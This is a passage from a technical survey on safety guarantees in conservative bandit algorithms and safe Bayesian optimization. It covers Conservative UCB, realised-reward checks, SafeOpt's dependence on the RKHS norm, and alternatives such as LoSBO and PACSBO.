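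But the proof requires the true weights to be inside the ellipsoid, and a radius twenty times smaller no longer ensures this. As a rough check, suppose that d = 10, δ = 0.05 and c = 1 in the ellipsoid's matrix V, and that feature vectors and weights have length at most 1. After 10,000 comparisons, the theorem's radius is about 54 and the tuned radius is 2.7. The estimate's typical distance from the true weights, measured in the same way, is at least 6. By a normal approximation, the tuned ellipsoid would contain the true weights less than 1% of the time. The original radius is larger than necessary, but the tuned ellipsoid is not a 95% confidence set under these assumptions. Deb and colleagues acknowledge that tuned multipliers "fall outside the theory" and that the safety they report is empirical.

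The evidence is also weaker than "zero violations" suggests, because they measured violations on the average of 50 runs. If five runs scored 90% of the baseline and the other 45 scored 100%, the average would be 99%, and the five failures would not show. Even 50 safe runs would be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 6%. Tuning on simulated problems helps only if the real ones are similar, and a company that tuned the width on its own visitors would risk the losses that the check should prevent.

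An ellipsoid that is too small can do lasting harm in this algorithm because the account adds credit based on the width, not on users' preferences. Suppose that every round offers the same items, and the learner wrongly drops all but one, whose true score is 0.12. It then shows this item against itself and learns nothing. Because the limit c is zero, the algorithm treats the item as the best one and gives it a score of 0.5. If the baseline's score is 0.4 and α is 0.05, the account grows by 0.12 in every round while the true budget falls by 0.26. The learner may take a very long time to reconsider the items it dropped, because the theoretical radius grows so slowly with the number of rounds.

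## 2021 to 2026: checks on rewards already received

Zonlex earns its money from the clicks it receives, but the running constraint applies to the sum of the pages' mean rewards, which can be quite different. Suppose an advertiser pays a flat fee, worth half a click, for every visitor who sees the old page. The baseline action always earns 0.5, so with α = 0.1 the floor rises by 0.45 per visitor. If Zonlex shows its first ten visitors a new page with a mean of 0.6, the expected total is 6 and the floor is 4.5, so the running constraint holds. But about 17% of the time the page gets four clicks or fewer, so Zonlex receives less than the floor.

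For this page, the chance that the received total is below the floor falls to about 0.1% after 100 visitors. A page with a mean of exactly 0.45 also satisfies the running constraint forever, but after 10,000 visitors its received total is below the floor about half the time, and more than 50 clicks below it about one time in six.

The reverse can happen too. If the first visitor clicks on a page with mean 0.2, the company has more than it needs, while the expected total is 0.25 below the floor. So in a single run neither promise implies the other. The promise about actual income is the realised constraint:

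> reward received in the first t rounds ≥ (1 − α) · t · μ₀ for every round t.

### A check without confidence intervals

If rewards are never negative and the baseline's reward is fixed and known, the learner can satisfy this constraint with certainty. Before round t, it allows the proposed action only if

> reward received in the first t − 1 rounds ≥ (1 − α) · t · μ₀.

In other words, the rewards already received must cover the next floor even if the proposed action earns nothing.

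The proof is by induction. The total and the floor both start at zero. Suppose the total is at or above the floor after round t − 1. If the learner plays the proposed action, the total was already at or above the floor for round t, and the new reward can't lower it because rewards are never negative. If the learner plays the baseline action, the total rises by μ₀ and the floor by only (1 − α)μ₀. In both cases the constraint holds after round t.

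This argument doesn't use probability, so it requires no noise scale σ, no δ and no fixed means. It holds for proposals from any learning rule, even a bad one, as long as the log is accurate.

The received total is certain to be at least (1 − α)μ₀t. Averaged over possible runs, it equals the total of the means, so the expected total of the means is also at least (1 − α)μ₀t. Conservative UCB needed δ = 1/n and a slightly stricter α to guarantee this.

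In the example with one new page of mean 0.6, the learner first plays nine baseline rounds, which earn 4.5, exactly the floor for round ten. It then shows the new page to the tenth visitor. If that visitor clicks, the learner can show the new page again, and otherwise it needs nine more baseline rounds. Over the whole run it plays about 21 baseline rounds on average, while Conservative UCB plays 1,468, or 289 with σ = 0.5.

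This check doesn't need to subtract an allowance for luck because its guarantee covers the rewards actually received, so a lucky click counts in full. The martingale check from 2020 also starts from received rewards, but it has to subtract the allowance because its guarantee covers mean rewards.

The check doesn't identify bad pages. Only the learning rule can decide to drop one.

### Its origin in adversarial bandits

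Wu and colleagues introduced this check in 2016, in the part of their paper on adversarial rewards. In that setting, an opponent who knows the learner's strategy but can't predict its random choices can set each reward to any value between 0 and 1. Actions then have no fixed means for a confidence interval to contain.

Their Theorem 7 applies to any learning algorithm whose regret stays below some limit R(t) at all times t, with probability at least 1 − δ. With the check added, the realised constraint always holds, and with probability at least 1 − δ the regret after n rounds is at most

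> t₀ + R(n), where t₀ is the last round t for which αμ₀t ≤ R(t) + μ₀.

So δ affects only the regret. If the bound on regret fails, the learner may learn badly, but it stays above the floor.

The value t₀ is an upper bound on the last baseline round, τ. Each earlier baseline round earned μ₀. The exploratory rounds fell short of μ₀ per round by at most R(τ) in total, because the regret bound also covers the comparison with the baseline. The total received was therefore at least μ₀(τ − 1) − R(τ), but it was below (1 − α)μ₀τ because the check failed. Together these give αμ₀τ < R(τ) + μ₀, so τ is at most t₀. The theorem then treats every round up to t₀ as a complete loss.

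Corollary 8 uses an algorithm by Gergely Neu. With L now standing for ln(4n²/δ), the regret is at most

> 7L · √(Kn · ln K) + 49 · K · ln K · L²/(αμ₀)².

The safety requirement thus adds regret of order KL²/(αμ₀)², up to the factor ln K, compared with KL/(αμ₀) for random rewards. For αμ₀ = 0.05, the factor 1/(αμ₀) is 20 and 1/(αμ₀)² is 400. With four new pages and δ = 0.05, t₀ is about 200 million rounds.

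Wu and colleagues left open whether this larger loss of reward comes from their algorithm, their analysis or the problem itself. An opponent who can work out when the learner must return to the baseline could make the new pages excellent in those rounds, which can't happen when each page's mean reward is fixed. This suggests, but does not prove, that some of the extra loss comes from the problem itself.

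### One method for several kinds of bandit

In *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, Du, Wang and Huang (2021) combined the same check with learning algorithms for random rewards. Their examples come from finance. An investor can leave money in a bank deposit or try stocks, and a start-up has to pay its debts from actual income. They describe earlier work as constraining expected reward, although the 2016 adversarial strategy already used received rewards. Their main contribution is the regret analysis.

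GenCB, a method from Du and colleagues, takes any standard bandit algorithm and plays its proposals whenever the check allows. The algorithm learns only from those rounds. Du and colleagues prove that GenCB's expected regret is at most the algorithm's own regret plus CΔ₀, where Δ₀ is the gap between the best action and the baseline, and C does not grow with n. This holds because, as with CLUCB, the gains from exploring eventually outgrow the algorithm's regret and any bad luck, so GenCB no longer needs the baseline.

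They apply the method to three kinds of problem. In the third, the learner chooses a set of items, such as the links of a route, and sees the reward of each item. The table leaves out logarithms of problem constants and factors such as the limits on vector lengths. H is the sum of 1/Δᵢ over the new actions that are worse than the best one.

| Problem | Regret from learning | Regret from baseline rounds |
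| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate actions | H · ln n | H · Δ₀/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)) |
| Linear model with d features | d · √n · ln n | d² · Δ₀/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)) |
| Sets chosen from K items | d · √n · ln(Kn) | (K + d)²/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)) |

A fixed loss can still be very large. A page only 0.001 worse than the best adds 1,000 to H, whereas such a small gap barely changes the 2016 bound for Conservative UCB. For the five actions in the 2016 simulations, the explicit formula in Du and colleagues' appendix allows about five billion baseline rounds.

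Their regret proof also appears to have a gap. It applies bounds that hold at a predetermined time to the last baseline round, but when that round occurs depends on the rewards. Bounds that hold at all times simultaneously would probably fix this. The safety proof doesn't use these bounds.

Du and colleagues ran simulations with rewards of 0 or 1, using 24 to 144 separate actions with mean rewards from 0.2 to 0.8 and a fixed baseline reward of 0.7. They ran each setting 50 times. GenCB returned to the baseline less often than the earlier conservative algorithms and had much lower regret. The algorithms ranked the same in the linear and combinatorial tests. But the older algorithms solve a different problem, because they protect expected reward and don't need every reward to be nonnegative.

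Du and colleagues also studied investors who dislike fluctuations. They score a run by ρ times its average reward minus the variance of its rewards, and keep this score above a share of the baseline's. Even playing the baseline action can lower the score, because switching between a steady reward and other rewards adds variance. Their guarantee therefore requires αρμ₀ > 2. For α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, ρ must exceed 40. Some of their simulated settings, including all those with ρ = 10, don't meet this condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

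### Random baselines and unlimited losses

If the baseline's reward is fixed but unknown, one baseline round is enough to learn it. A random reward is much harder to handle. Suppose the advertiser's fee ends and the old page again earns clicks, with a mean of 0.5. Half the time, the first visitor doesn't click, and the total is then zero, below the floor of 0.45. Even a company that never experiments can break this version of the realised constraint, so no check can guarantee that the constraint holds.

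The floor could instead depend on what the old page would have earned from the same visitors. The 2016 paper first states the constraint this way. Du and colleagues note that their method still works if the baseline's reward always lies in a known interval whose lower end is above zero. The learner never sees what the old page would have earned from someone who saw the new one, so the check has to use the upper end of that interval.

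If the fee varies between 0.48 and 0.52, the learner needs at most ten baseline rounds before its first try, instead of nine. With clicks, the lower end is zero, and the check must count every visitor to the new page as someone who would have clicked on the old one. The floor then rises by 0.9 for each of these visitors. A new page with mean 0.6 reduces the surplus by 0.3 per visitor on average, while a baseline round adds 0.05. In the long run, six out of seven visitors would still see the old page, so regret would grow linearly.

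A company that knows the old page's mean, μ₀, can instead count each baseline round as μ₀ in the check, whatever the visitor does. The expected total is then still at or above the floor, but the actual total can fall below it because of bad luck in the baseline rounds. After 21 baseline rounds, the difference between the actual and counted clicks in those rounds has a standard deviation of about 2.3 clicks.

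The check also requires a limit on losses. If a visitor to a new page could cost the company up to five clicks' worth of refunds, the check would have to replace zero with −5, and the first try would need 109 baseline rounds. Normally distributed rewards have no lower limit, so no surplus is large enough to cover the worst case. A check based on confidence intervals can handle such rewards because it requires a noise scale and a lower limit on the means, rather than a limit on every reward.

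### A limit on each single outcome

In medicine, the limit usually has to apply to each patient separately. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, limit the realised side effect of each dose. The learner sees a patient's features and chooses a dose between 0 and 1. A known increasing function g converts it into an effective dose, which multiplies both the average side effect and the noise:

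> side effect = g(dose) · (mean at full dose + noise).

They require the side effect to stay below a limit τ with probability at least 1 − δ for each patient. If the noise is κ-sub-Gaussian, it is enough that

> g(dose) · (mean at full dose + κ · √(2 · ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

Suppose the limit τ is 1, the mean side effect at full dose is 0.8, and the noise scale κ is 0.3. A rule that limits only the expected side effect allows the full dose, but 25% of patients would exceed the limit if the noise were normal. With δ = 0.05, the new rule reduces the effective dose to 0.65, and about 0.7% of patients would exceed the limit under the same noise.

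This δ applies to each patient, whereas the δ in Conservative UCB covers a whole run. Here, δ = 0.05 allows an average of 50 bad outcomes among 1,000 patients. Keeping the chance of any bad outcome below 5% with a union bound would require lowering the effective dose to 0.47.

The mean is unknown, so the algorithm uses the highest value in its confidence set. A second parameter, δ′, is the probability that this set does not contain the true value. The chance of a bad outcome for a given patient is therefore at most δ + δ′. The algorithm can start without a known treatment because a dose of zero has no side effect, and the assumed limits on the model's parameters also allow a small positive dose.

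Regret is of order d√n, ignoring logarithms, and doesn't depend on δ. But regret here compares the learner with the best policy under the same rule, so it leaves out the benefit that everyone loses when the rule reduces the dose.

Dragazis and Pacchiano found violations in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13% to 24% for a method that limits only the mean side effect. The higher rate is consistent with that method working as designed, because a dose whose mean side effect is exactly at the limit exceeds it half the time under symmetric noise. The researchers also used battery data, with current as the dose and temperature as the side effect. They fitted a linear model to about half of the data and treated it as the truth, so this test can't show whether the model's assumptions hold for real batteries.

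### When nobody knows how the rewards arise

The interval-free check is safe with both random and adversarial rewards, but its regret depends on the learning algorithm it is used with. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) introduces DUET, an algorithm that adapts to either kind of reward without the kind being specified in advance. DUET protects the baseline more tightly than a percentage floor does, but only in expectation.

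DUET follows its learning rule with probability w and the baseline with probability 1 − w, starting at w = 1/2. It works with losses instead of rewards, and estimates them by dividing each observed loss by the probability of observing it. Let M be the largest possible loss in one round and R an allowance for the learning rule's regret. Two tests control w:

1. If the learning rule's estimated regret exceeds R, DUET doubles R, restarts the learning rule and resets w to M/R.
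2. Otherwise, if the baseline's estimated loss exceeds that of the best fixed action by more than 4R, DUET doubles w (up to 1) and restarts the learning rule.

When the second test doubles w, the learning rule has outperformed the baseline by at least 3R on the estimated losses. It determined only a share w of the choices, so DUET has gained at least 3wR. The gains from all such phases cover what the next phase can lose at its higher w, except for at most 2M per value of R. R doubles each time it changes, so it takes only about log₂ n values.

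For single pages, if the baseline rule shows every page to at least 10% of visitors, the theorem limits the expected shortfall against the baseline to 42 clicks after 10,000 visitors and 56 after a million. The running constraint, with α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, would allow a shortfall of 500 clicks after 10,000 visitors and 50,000 after a million. Regret against the best page is of order √n, up to logarithmic factors, if rewards are adversarial, and grows only like a power of ln n if rewards are random and one page is best.

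Requiring the baseline to already try every page is a serious restriction, but Hu and colleagues prove that it can't simply be dropped. If the baseline always shows the old page, an algorithm that never loses more than order ln n to it must, in some cases, lose order n/ln n to the best page. The running constraint avoids this problem because the loss it allows grows in proportion to n.

Zonlex could meet the requirement by showing the old page to 60% of its visitors and each of four new pages to 10%. But if each new page averages 0.2 clicks per visitor, this baseline rule earns only 0.38 clicks per visitor. DUET would then protect a rule that earns less than the manager's floor of 0.45.

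## 2024 to 2026: what a wrong smoothness constant does

Under the running constraint, a surplus from earlier rounds can often absorb the error from one wrong interval. The per-action constraint requires each action to be safe on its own, so a single lower bound that is too high can lead to an unsafe action that earlier rounds can't offset. For example, if an engineer is tuning a drone's controller and one setting makes the drone crash, it doesn't help that the drone flew well with the previous fifty.

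The stage-wise linear methods met this constraint with intervals from a linear model. But a controller's performance is rarely a weighted sum of its settings, so robotics researchers use a more flexible model. The width of its intervals depends on an assumed limit on how sharply performance can change from one setting to the next, and someone has to choose that limit before the first flight.

### SafeOpt

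Yanan Sui and colleagues published the algorithm SafeOpt in 2015. It searches for the setting x with the highest value f(x), and every setting it tries must have a value of at least h. The engineer supplies at least one setting already known to be safe. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, note that engineers can often get such settings from a simulation or knowledge of the robot, though the settings may perform poorly.

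SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a model in which the values at different settings are jointly normal and nearby settings have similar values. A function called the kernel gives the correlation. A common choice is

> k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)),

where ℓ is the length scale. Two settings one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, and at three length scales it is 0.01. From the measurements so far, the model computes a mean and a standard deviation for every setting, including those nobody has tried. The confidence interval is mean(x) ± β · sd(x). SafeOpt then repeats four steps:

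1. It updates the intervals, keeping only the part of each interval that was also in the earlier ones.
2. It adds a setting x′ to the safe set if some safe setting x has a lower bound of at least h + L · |x − x′|. L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on the slope of f.
3. It picks out the safe settings that could still be the best, and those that could enlarge the safe set if their value turned out to be high.
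4. Of these, it tries the one with the widest interval.

Many robotics implementations leave out L and count a setting as safe if its own lower bound is at least h. In both versions, the safe set grows gradually from the starting settings. The search will not cross an unsafe region to reach a better setting beyond it, so the aim is only to find the best setting it can reach safely.

Sui and colleagues defined safety as a minimum level of performance. Berkenkamp and colleagues separated safety from performance, because a controller that reacts very strongly can follow a path closely on average and still overshoot or exceed the limits on its control inputs. Their version, which they tested on a quadrotor, has a separate function for each safety limit and allows a setting only if it meets all the limits with high probability.

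### The RKHS norm

The intervals need a limit on a quantity called the RKHS norm (RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of functions that belongs to a kernel). Each of these functions is a weighted sum of bumps shaped like the kernel, or a limit of such sums:

> f(x) = a₁ · k(x, x₁) + a₂ · k(x, x₂) + …

The square of its norm is the sum of aᵢ · aⱼ · k(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i and j. A single bump of height 2 has norm 2. The norm is large when a function changes a lot over a short distance, because neighbouring bumps must then have large weights of opposite sign.

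When two settings are half a length scale apart, a function with the value 1 at both needs a norm of at least 1.03, while one that falls from 1 to −1 between them needs at least 4.1. At a fifth of a length scale, the same fall needs at least 10. The norm therefore depends on the kernel as well as the function. If the settings are 0.1 apart, the fall needs a norm of at least 4.1 when the length scale ℓ is 0.2, and at least 10 when ℓ is 0.5.

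The norm enters the intervals because measurements at some settings don't fix the values at others. If the measurements are exact and f has norm at most B, then

> |f(x) − mean(x)| ≤ B · sd(x),

and no smaller multiple of sd(x) covers every such function. With noise of scale σ, a valid multiplier is

> β = B + √(ln det(I + K/σ²) + 2 · ln(1/δ)),

where K contains the correlations between the measured settings. For σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, β is B + 3.7 after one measurement. CLUCB needed a similar limit B on the length of its weight vector, but a model with a few features soon has data in every direction. A Gaussian process always has settings with little data nearby, and there the interval depends heavily on B.

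B controls how large each step can be. Suppose the threshold is 0 and an exact measurement at the starting setting gives 1. If the check doesn't use L, it allows the next setting to be at most 0.1 length scales away when B is 10, and 0.385 when B is 2.5. But a function whose norm is really 10 can fall from 1 to about −2.8 over 0.385 length scales.

### A norm of 10 entered as 2.5

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) measured how often such errors lead to unsafe actions. As far as they knew, every existing implementation of SafeOpt replaced the theoretical β with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, which removes the guarantee.

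They first tested the intervals alone. They generated 100 random functions with norm 10 and drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements for each. With β = 2, a function left its interval at one or more inputs in an average of 2,727 of its 10,000 sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. This spread is so wide that the intervals must have almost always held for some functions and almost always failed for others.

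They then ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 measurements per run. They set the threshold slightly below the function's average value, so that part of the range was unsafe. L was the function's steepest slope plus 10%, and δ was 0.01 for the runs with a theoretical β. The last column shows how far the final choice had moved from the threshold (0%) towards the true optimum (100%).

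| Multiplier or assumed norm | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, all functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Norm 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Norm 10 (the true value) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Norm 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

With an assumed norm of 2.5, the search tried an unsafe setting in 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the worst function, while δ = 0.01 allows 100 on average. Fiedler and colleagues changed only the assumed norm, so the noise scale, the slope limit and the formula for β were still correct.

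The average over all functions was 0.859%, below the permitted 1%, but the guarantee applies to each function separately. A developer who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the check worked. An engineer has only one drone, and if its performance curve resembles the worst function, the good results on the other 99 don't help.

With the correct norm, none of the million runs was unsafe, although the chosen δ allowed for 10,000. The theoretical intervals are therefore much wider than these functions required, and most functions stayed safe even when the norm was set to a quarter of its correct value. This may be why rules of thumb have worked in many applications. Fiedler and colleagues accept those reports of success, but conclude that SafeOpt as people use it gives cautious behaviour rather than a hard guarantee.

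They also tried a different kernel with a length scale four times too large, and again found violations. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs but only 943 in 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function, which can't both be right. Some violations are still to be expected, since a longer length scale usually increases the same function's norm.

### Why engineers don't know the norm

An engineer might know that a motor can't exceed a certain torque, or that doubling a gain roughly halves the response time. According to Fiedler and colleagues, engineers currently have no way to turn such knowledge into a number for the RKHS norm, except in trivial cases.

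For some kernels, the norm can be written as a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation. This helps explain what the norm means, but computing it requires knowing the whole function. Other formulas use the function's values at a finite number of settings. A safety check needs an upper bound on the norm, but these formulas generally give only lower bounds, as in the example with two settings, because the function could take any values between the measurements.

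Most learning methods that use kernels don't need a value for the smoothness constant, which is an assumed upper bound on the function's norm. Their theory requires only that the norm is finite. SafeOpt uses the constant to decide what it may try next. It has no tuning phase in which to correct the constant, because the tuning runs would also have to be safe.

### Safe sets that stop growing

Entering a very large norm B as a precaution shrinks the permitted step roughly in proportion to 1/B. In the example with the starting value 1, the step falls from 0.1 length scales for a norm of 10 to 0.05 for a norm of 20. In the experiments by Fiedler and colleagues, 30% of runs never started when the norm was correct, and 68% never started when it was doubled.

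The learner could measure the starting setting repeatedly to narrow its interval there. This is slow, because halving the standard deviation takes four times as many measurements, and each one is an experiment on a real machine. It also doesn't remove the uncertainty about other settings.

SafeOpt usually searches a grid of settings, and the grid can also stop the search. If the permitted step is smaller than the grid spacing, no new setting passes the check. With ℓ = 0.1 and B = 10, the step in the example is about 0.01. A grid that fine has 100 points for one parameter between 0 and 1, and a trillion for six such parameters.

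Fiedler and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know the norm can't judge whether a given guess is conservative. If an engineer enters 20, the true norm could be 10 or 200.

### LoSBO: a limit on the slope

Their own algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), removes the norm from the safety check. It still uses a Gaussian process to decide which safe settings to try, but adds a setting x to the safe set only if an earlier measurement y at some setting x′ satisfies

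> y − E − L · |x − x′| ≥ h.

Here E is a limit on the size of the noise in any single measurement. The true value at x′ is at least y − E, and f can't fall by more than L · |x − x′| between x′ and x, so f(x) is at least h. There is no δ because the result is certain if L and E are correct.

The multiplier β no longer affects safety, so the engineer can tune it freely. With β = 2, LoSBO reached 90.90% of the possible improvement, only 0.018% of its runs never started, and none were unsafe. But the theorem guaranteed that safety, because Fiedler and colleagues always computed L from the true function and set E to twice the true noise limit. They varied the kernel and the length scale, which LoSBO doesn't use for safety, but never tested a wrong L.

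A wrong L is just as dangerous as a wrong norm. Suppose a measurement gives y = 1, with safety threshold h = 0, noise bound E = 0.02 and L = 5. LoSBO then allows every setting within 0.196 of the measured one. If the true slope can reach 10, the value at that distance could be as low as −0.98, which is below the threshold. An E that is too small is also dangerous, because one unusually high reading can add an unsafe setting to the safe set, and LoSBO never removes settings from it.

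L is at least easier to discuss with an engineer than the norm, because it limits how much performance can change when a gain changes by one unit. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving L from physics or a detailed simulation in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a short version of their work for control engineers. They say that practitioners must judge this case by case. They do not consider estimating L from measurements on the real machine a solution, because those measurements would already have to be safe.

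There is also a mathematical reason to prefer L. With the squared exponential kernel, a function of norm at most B has a slope of at most B/ℓ, so knowing B also gives a limit on the slope, although it may be a loose one. A limit on the slope doesn't limit the norm, so in this respect LoSBO requires less knowledge.

However, LoSBO requires noise to stay within a fixed limit, which rules out normal noise, while SafeOpt allows any sub-Gaussian noise. LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's proof that the search will approach the best setting it can safely reach. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO could fail to explore properly in unusual cases, though they saw no such failure in their experiments. They also tested a variant called LoS-GP-UCB, which doesn't use the grid, with up to ten parameters.

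### Estimating the norm during the search

Other researchers want to keep the norm-based guarantee. In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) object that the constants in LoSBO are usually unknown too, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is itself delicate. They propose estimating the norm from the data instead.

The norm of the model's mean curve is easy to compute, but it tends to approach the true norm from below as measurements accumulate, so using it directly would be unsafe. PACSBO trains a neural network on artificial functions to predict the true norm from the sequence of these norms. It then generates many random functions that fit the measurements up to noise, and checks that the prediction is at least their average norm plus a margin for sampling error. If the prediction is still too low after the largest permitted number of random functions, PACSBO multiplies it by a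 safety factor.

In an example with a true norm of 1, the check required an estimate of at least 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The estimate can therefore start high and fall as data arrives, which makes the search less cautious. PACSBO also estimates separate norms for smaller regions around the measurements, so one rough region doesn't slow down the search everywhere.

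The proof assumes that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the true function. Tokmak and colleagues concede that this assumption can fail, especially when the true norm is large and there are few measurements. Whether it holds also depends on how they generate the random functions. Each function is a sum of bumps. Some of the weights make it fit the data, and the rest are random numbers between −a and a, where the user chooses a. With 100 random weights and no data yet, the typical norm is about 5.8 · a, so the user has to guess a instead of B.

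In one test, the true norm was 2 and both guesses were too low. SafeOpt, with an assumed norm of 0.4, tried an unsafe setting, while PACSBO, with a = 0.04, stayed safe. By the same calculation, the typical random function in this test had a norm of about 0.23 before any data, so PACSBO's safety must have come mainly from the neural network, whose predictions have no guarantee. On a real pendulum, PACSBO tried 15 settings without a failure.

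### A stronger theorem and what it allows

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) went further in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* and proved that the whole search is safe with a stated probability. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions and sorts them by norm. With their settings, it can drop roughly the 78 largest norms and use the next largest as the estimate, unless the neural network predicts a higher value. It keeps the lowest estimate so far, so an estimate that is too low affects all later rounds.

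The new assumption is that the norm of the true function is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. The theorem then allows two kinds of failure. The estimate may be below the true norm, with probability up to 0.1 in their experiments, or the noise may be unlucky, with probability up to 0.01. The guaranteed probability of a safe search is

> (1 − 0.1) · (1 − 0.01) = 0.891,

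and even this holds only with 99% confidence, because the random functions themselves may be unrepresentative. The theorem would therefore allow about 11% of searches to try an unsafe setting, not far from the 13.38% that Fiedler and colleagues found on their worst function with a wrong norm. The user can ask for more. With the same 1,000 functions, the first probability could be 0.01, but the algorithm could then drop only the two largest norms, and the search would be slower.

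In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low in only two cases. But the test functions had norms between 1 and 10 and were sums of the same kind of bumps as the random functions. The random functions have 500 weights between −1 and 1, which gives them a typical norm of about 13 before any data, so the estimate starts above every norm in the test. The result supports the method for functions of this kind, but it can't show that a real robot's performance curve is one of them.

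Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge this. Nobody can sample from the process that produced the real function, and they describe their assumption as essentially a Bayesian prior. They reply to critics that every safe method needs some assumption about how quickly the function can change, and that a fixed limit on the norm or the slope is also prior knowledge. They consider estimating a Lipschitz constant about as hard as estimating the norm. Their method can at least adjust its estimate as data comes in, whereas a wrong fixed guess is never corrected.

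In simulations on a function with norm 5, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings when the assumed norm was 1 and didn't find the optimum in time when the assumed norm was 25. The new algorithm stayed safe and found the optimum. It also stayed safe in six simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander that sometimes crashed under SafeOpt with a small assumed norm. In the two tasks with the most parameters, SafeOpt barely explored even with a small assumed norm, because its grid was too coarse. The new algorithm, which places a separate fine grid around each measurement, still made progress.

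But all its data comes from settings that passed the check, and the function may behave very differently just beyond them. Tokmak and colleagues give an example in which the distance from a target is multiplied by a number a at every time step. If a is 0.9999, a starting distance of 1 shrinks almost to zero after 100,000 steps. If a is 1.0001, it grows to about 22,000. They use it to argue for local norms, since a search that stays in the smooth region doesn't need a norm for the rough one. However, the search still needs a limit on how close to the edge it may go, and measurements from the smooth region may give little indication of where the edge is.

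### A rover with a known slope limit

In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (September 2026), Murali, Deka and Baumann returned to using a Lipschitz constant, which they suggest can be more intuitive to estimate from data. Dominik Baumann also co-authored both papers on estimating the norm.

Their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, is for an agent such as a Mars rover that moves from place to place. A place is useful only if the rover can reach it through safe places and get back, so the algorithm checks both, using a map of which action leads where. It needs this map, a safe starting area, the noise scale σ and the slope limit L, but no norm.

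In place of a Gaussian process, it uses a weighted average of the measurements within a distance w of each place. This is much cheaper to update. The half-width of the interval is

> L · w + an allowance for noise.

The first term allows for differences between the nearby places and the one in question. Only the second term shrinks with more data. In the experiments, L was 0.08 and w was 1, so the half-width was always above 0.08. The Martian test measured safety by the tangent of the ground's slope and set the limit at 29 degrees. No number of measurements near a place can therefore prove it safe if their average corresponds to more than about 25 degrees. The rover can still enter such a place if measurements of flatter ground close by prove it safe.

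In the Martian test, CoLSAFE-MDP had no violations, while the older method, which uses a Gaussian process, had one. Murali and colleagues also report that CoLSAFE-MDP certified nearly three times as many places as safe, 1,979 compared with 674. But the 40 by 40 grid they describe has only 1,600 places, so 1,979 can't be right unless it is a count of something else.

For a rover, L limits how quickly the steepness of the ground can change from one place to the next. Mission planners could estimate it from orbital images before the rover moves, whereas no engineer can estimate the norm of an unknown performance curve beforehand. Murali and colleagues instead kept L = 0.08 from their tests on randomly generated grids, so the experiment doesn't show how well anyone could choose L for real terrain.

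## Changing rewards, wrong models and corrupted data

Under the running constraint, the damage from a wrong assumption depends on whether the resulting error disappears from the estimated budget as new rewards arrive or grows with every round.

The four-part split of the estimate's error limits the damage. Conservative UCB explores only when its estimate ξₜ is at least zero, and baseline rounds only raise the budget, so the true budget can never be further below zero than the amount by which the estimate was too high:

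> hidden shortfall ≤ noise + record error + baseline error + next-action error − margin.

The growth rates in this table follow from the inequality. They are an original derivation, not a published result.

| What is wrong | Largest hidden shortfall after T rounds |
| --- | --- |
| The new pages' means change | about one round's reward |
| The noise scale σ is too small | of order √T |
| The log contains C false clicks in total | about C |
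| The log overstates the rewards by a fixed amount per round | proportional to T |
| The baseline's mean is too low | proportional to T |

### Errors that an honest log corrects

Suppose the new pages' means change over time, but the log, the noise scale σ and the baseline's mean are correct. The margin then still covers the noise with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the only remaining error is the next-action error, which is at most 1 for clicks.

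In the example with one new page of mean 0.6, if the mean drops to 0.2 after the page's first 1,000 visitors, the check lets 15 more visitors see the page and then blocks it. At that point, the true budget is still about 220 clicks above zero. After that, each further try requires seven or eight baseline rounds. Learning suffers much more than safety, because the old clicks keep the page's upper bound high. The optimistic rule keeps proposing the page until about 1,560 visitors have seen it since the drop.

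If σ is too small, the margin may no longer cover the noise, but good and bad luck partly cancel out. For clicks, the probability that the summed noise ever exceeds x within T rounds is at most exp(−2x²/T). So even with σ = 0, which removes the margin altogether, the shortfall stays below 124 clicks over 10,000 visitors in at least 95% of runs. Over a million visitors, the limit is about 1,225 clicks.

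The constant can be large when rewards vary a lot. Suppose a page earns 0.6 per visitor before refunds, but one visitor in 10,000 demands a refund worth 5,000 clicks, so its true mean is 0.1. If 5,000 visitors see the page, there is a 61% chance that none of them demands a refund. In that case, the visits still reduce the true budget by 1,750, but the loss does not appear in the log.

Heavy-tailed rewards may have infinite variance. If only the expected p-th power of the noise's absolute value is finite, for some p between 1 and 2, the noise summed over T rounds can reach order T^(1/p). For p = 1.5 this is T^(2/3), which is larger than the √T of ordinary noise but smaller than the order-T error from a biased log.

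### A wrong noise scale hurts learning more

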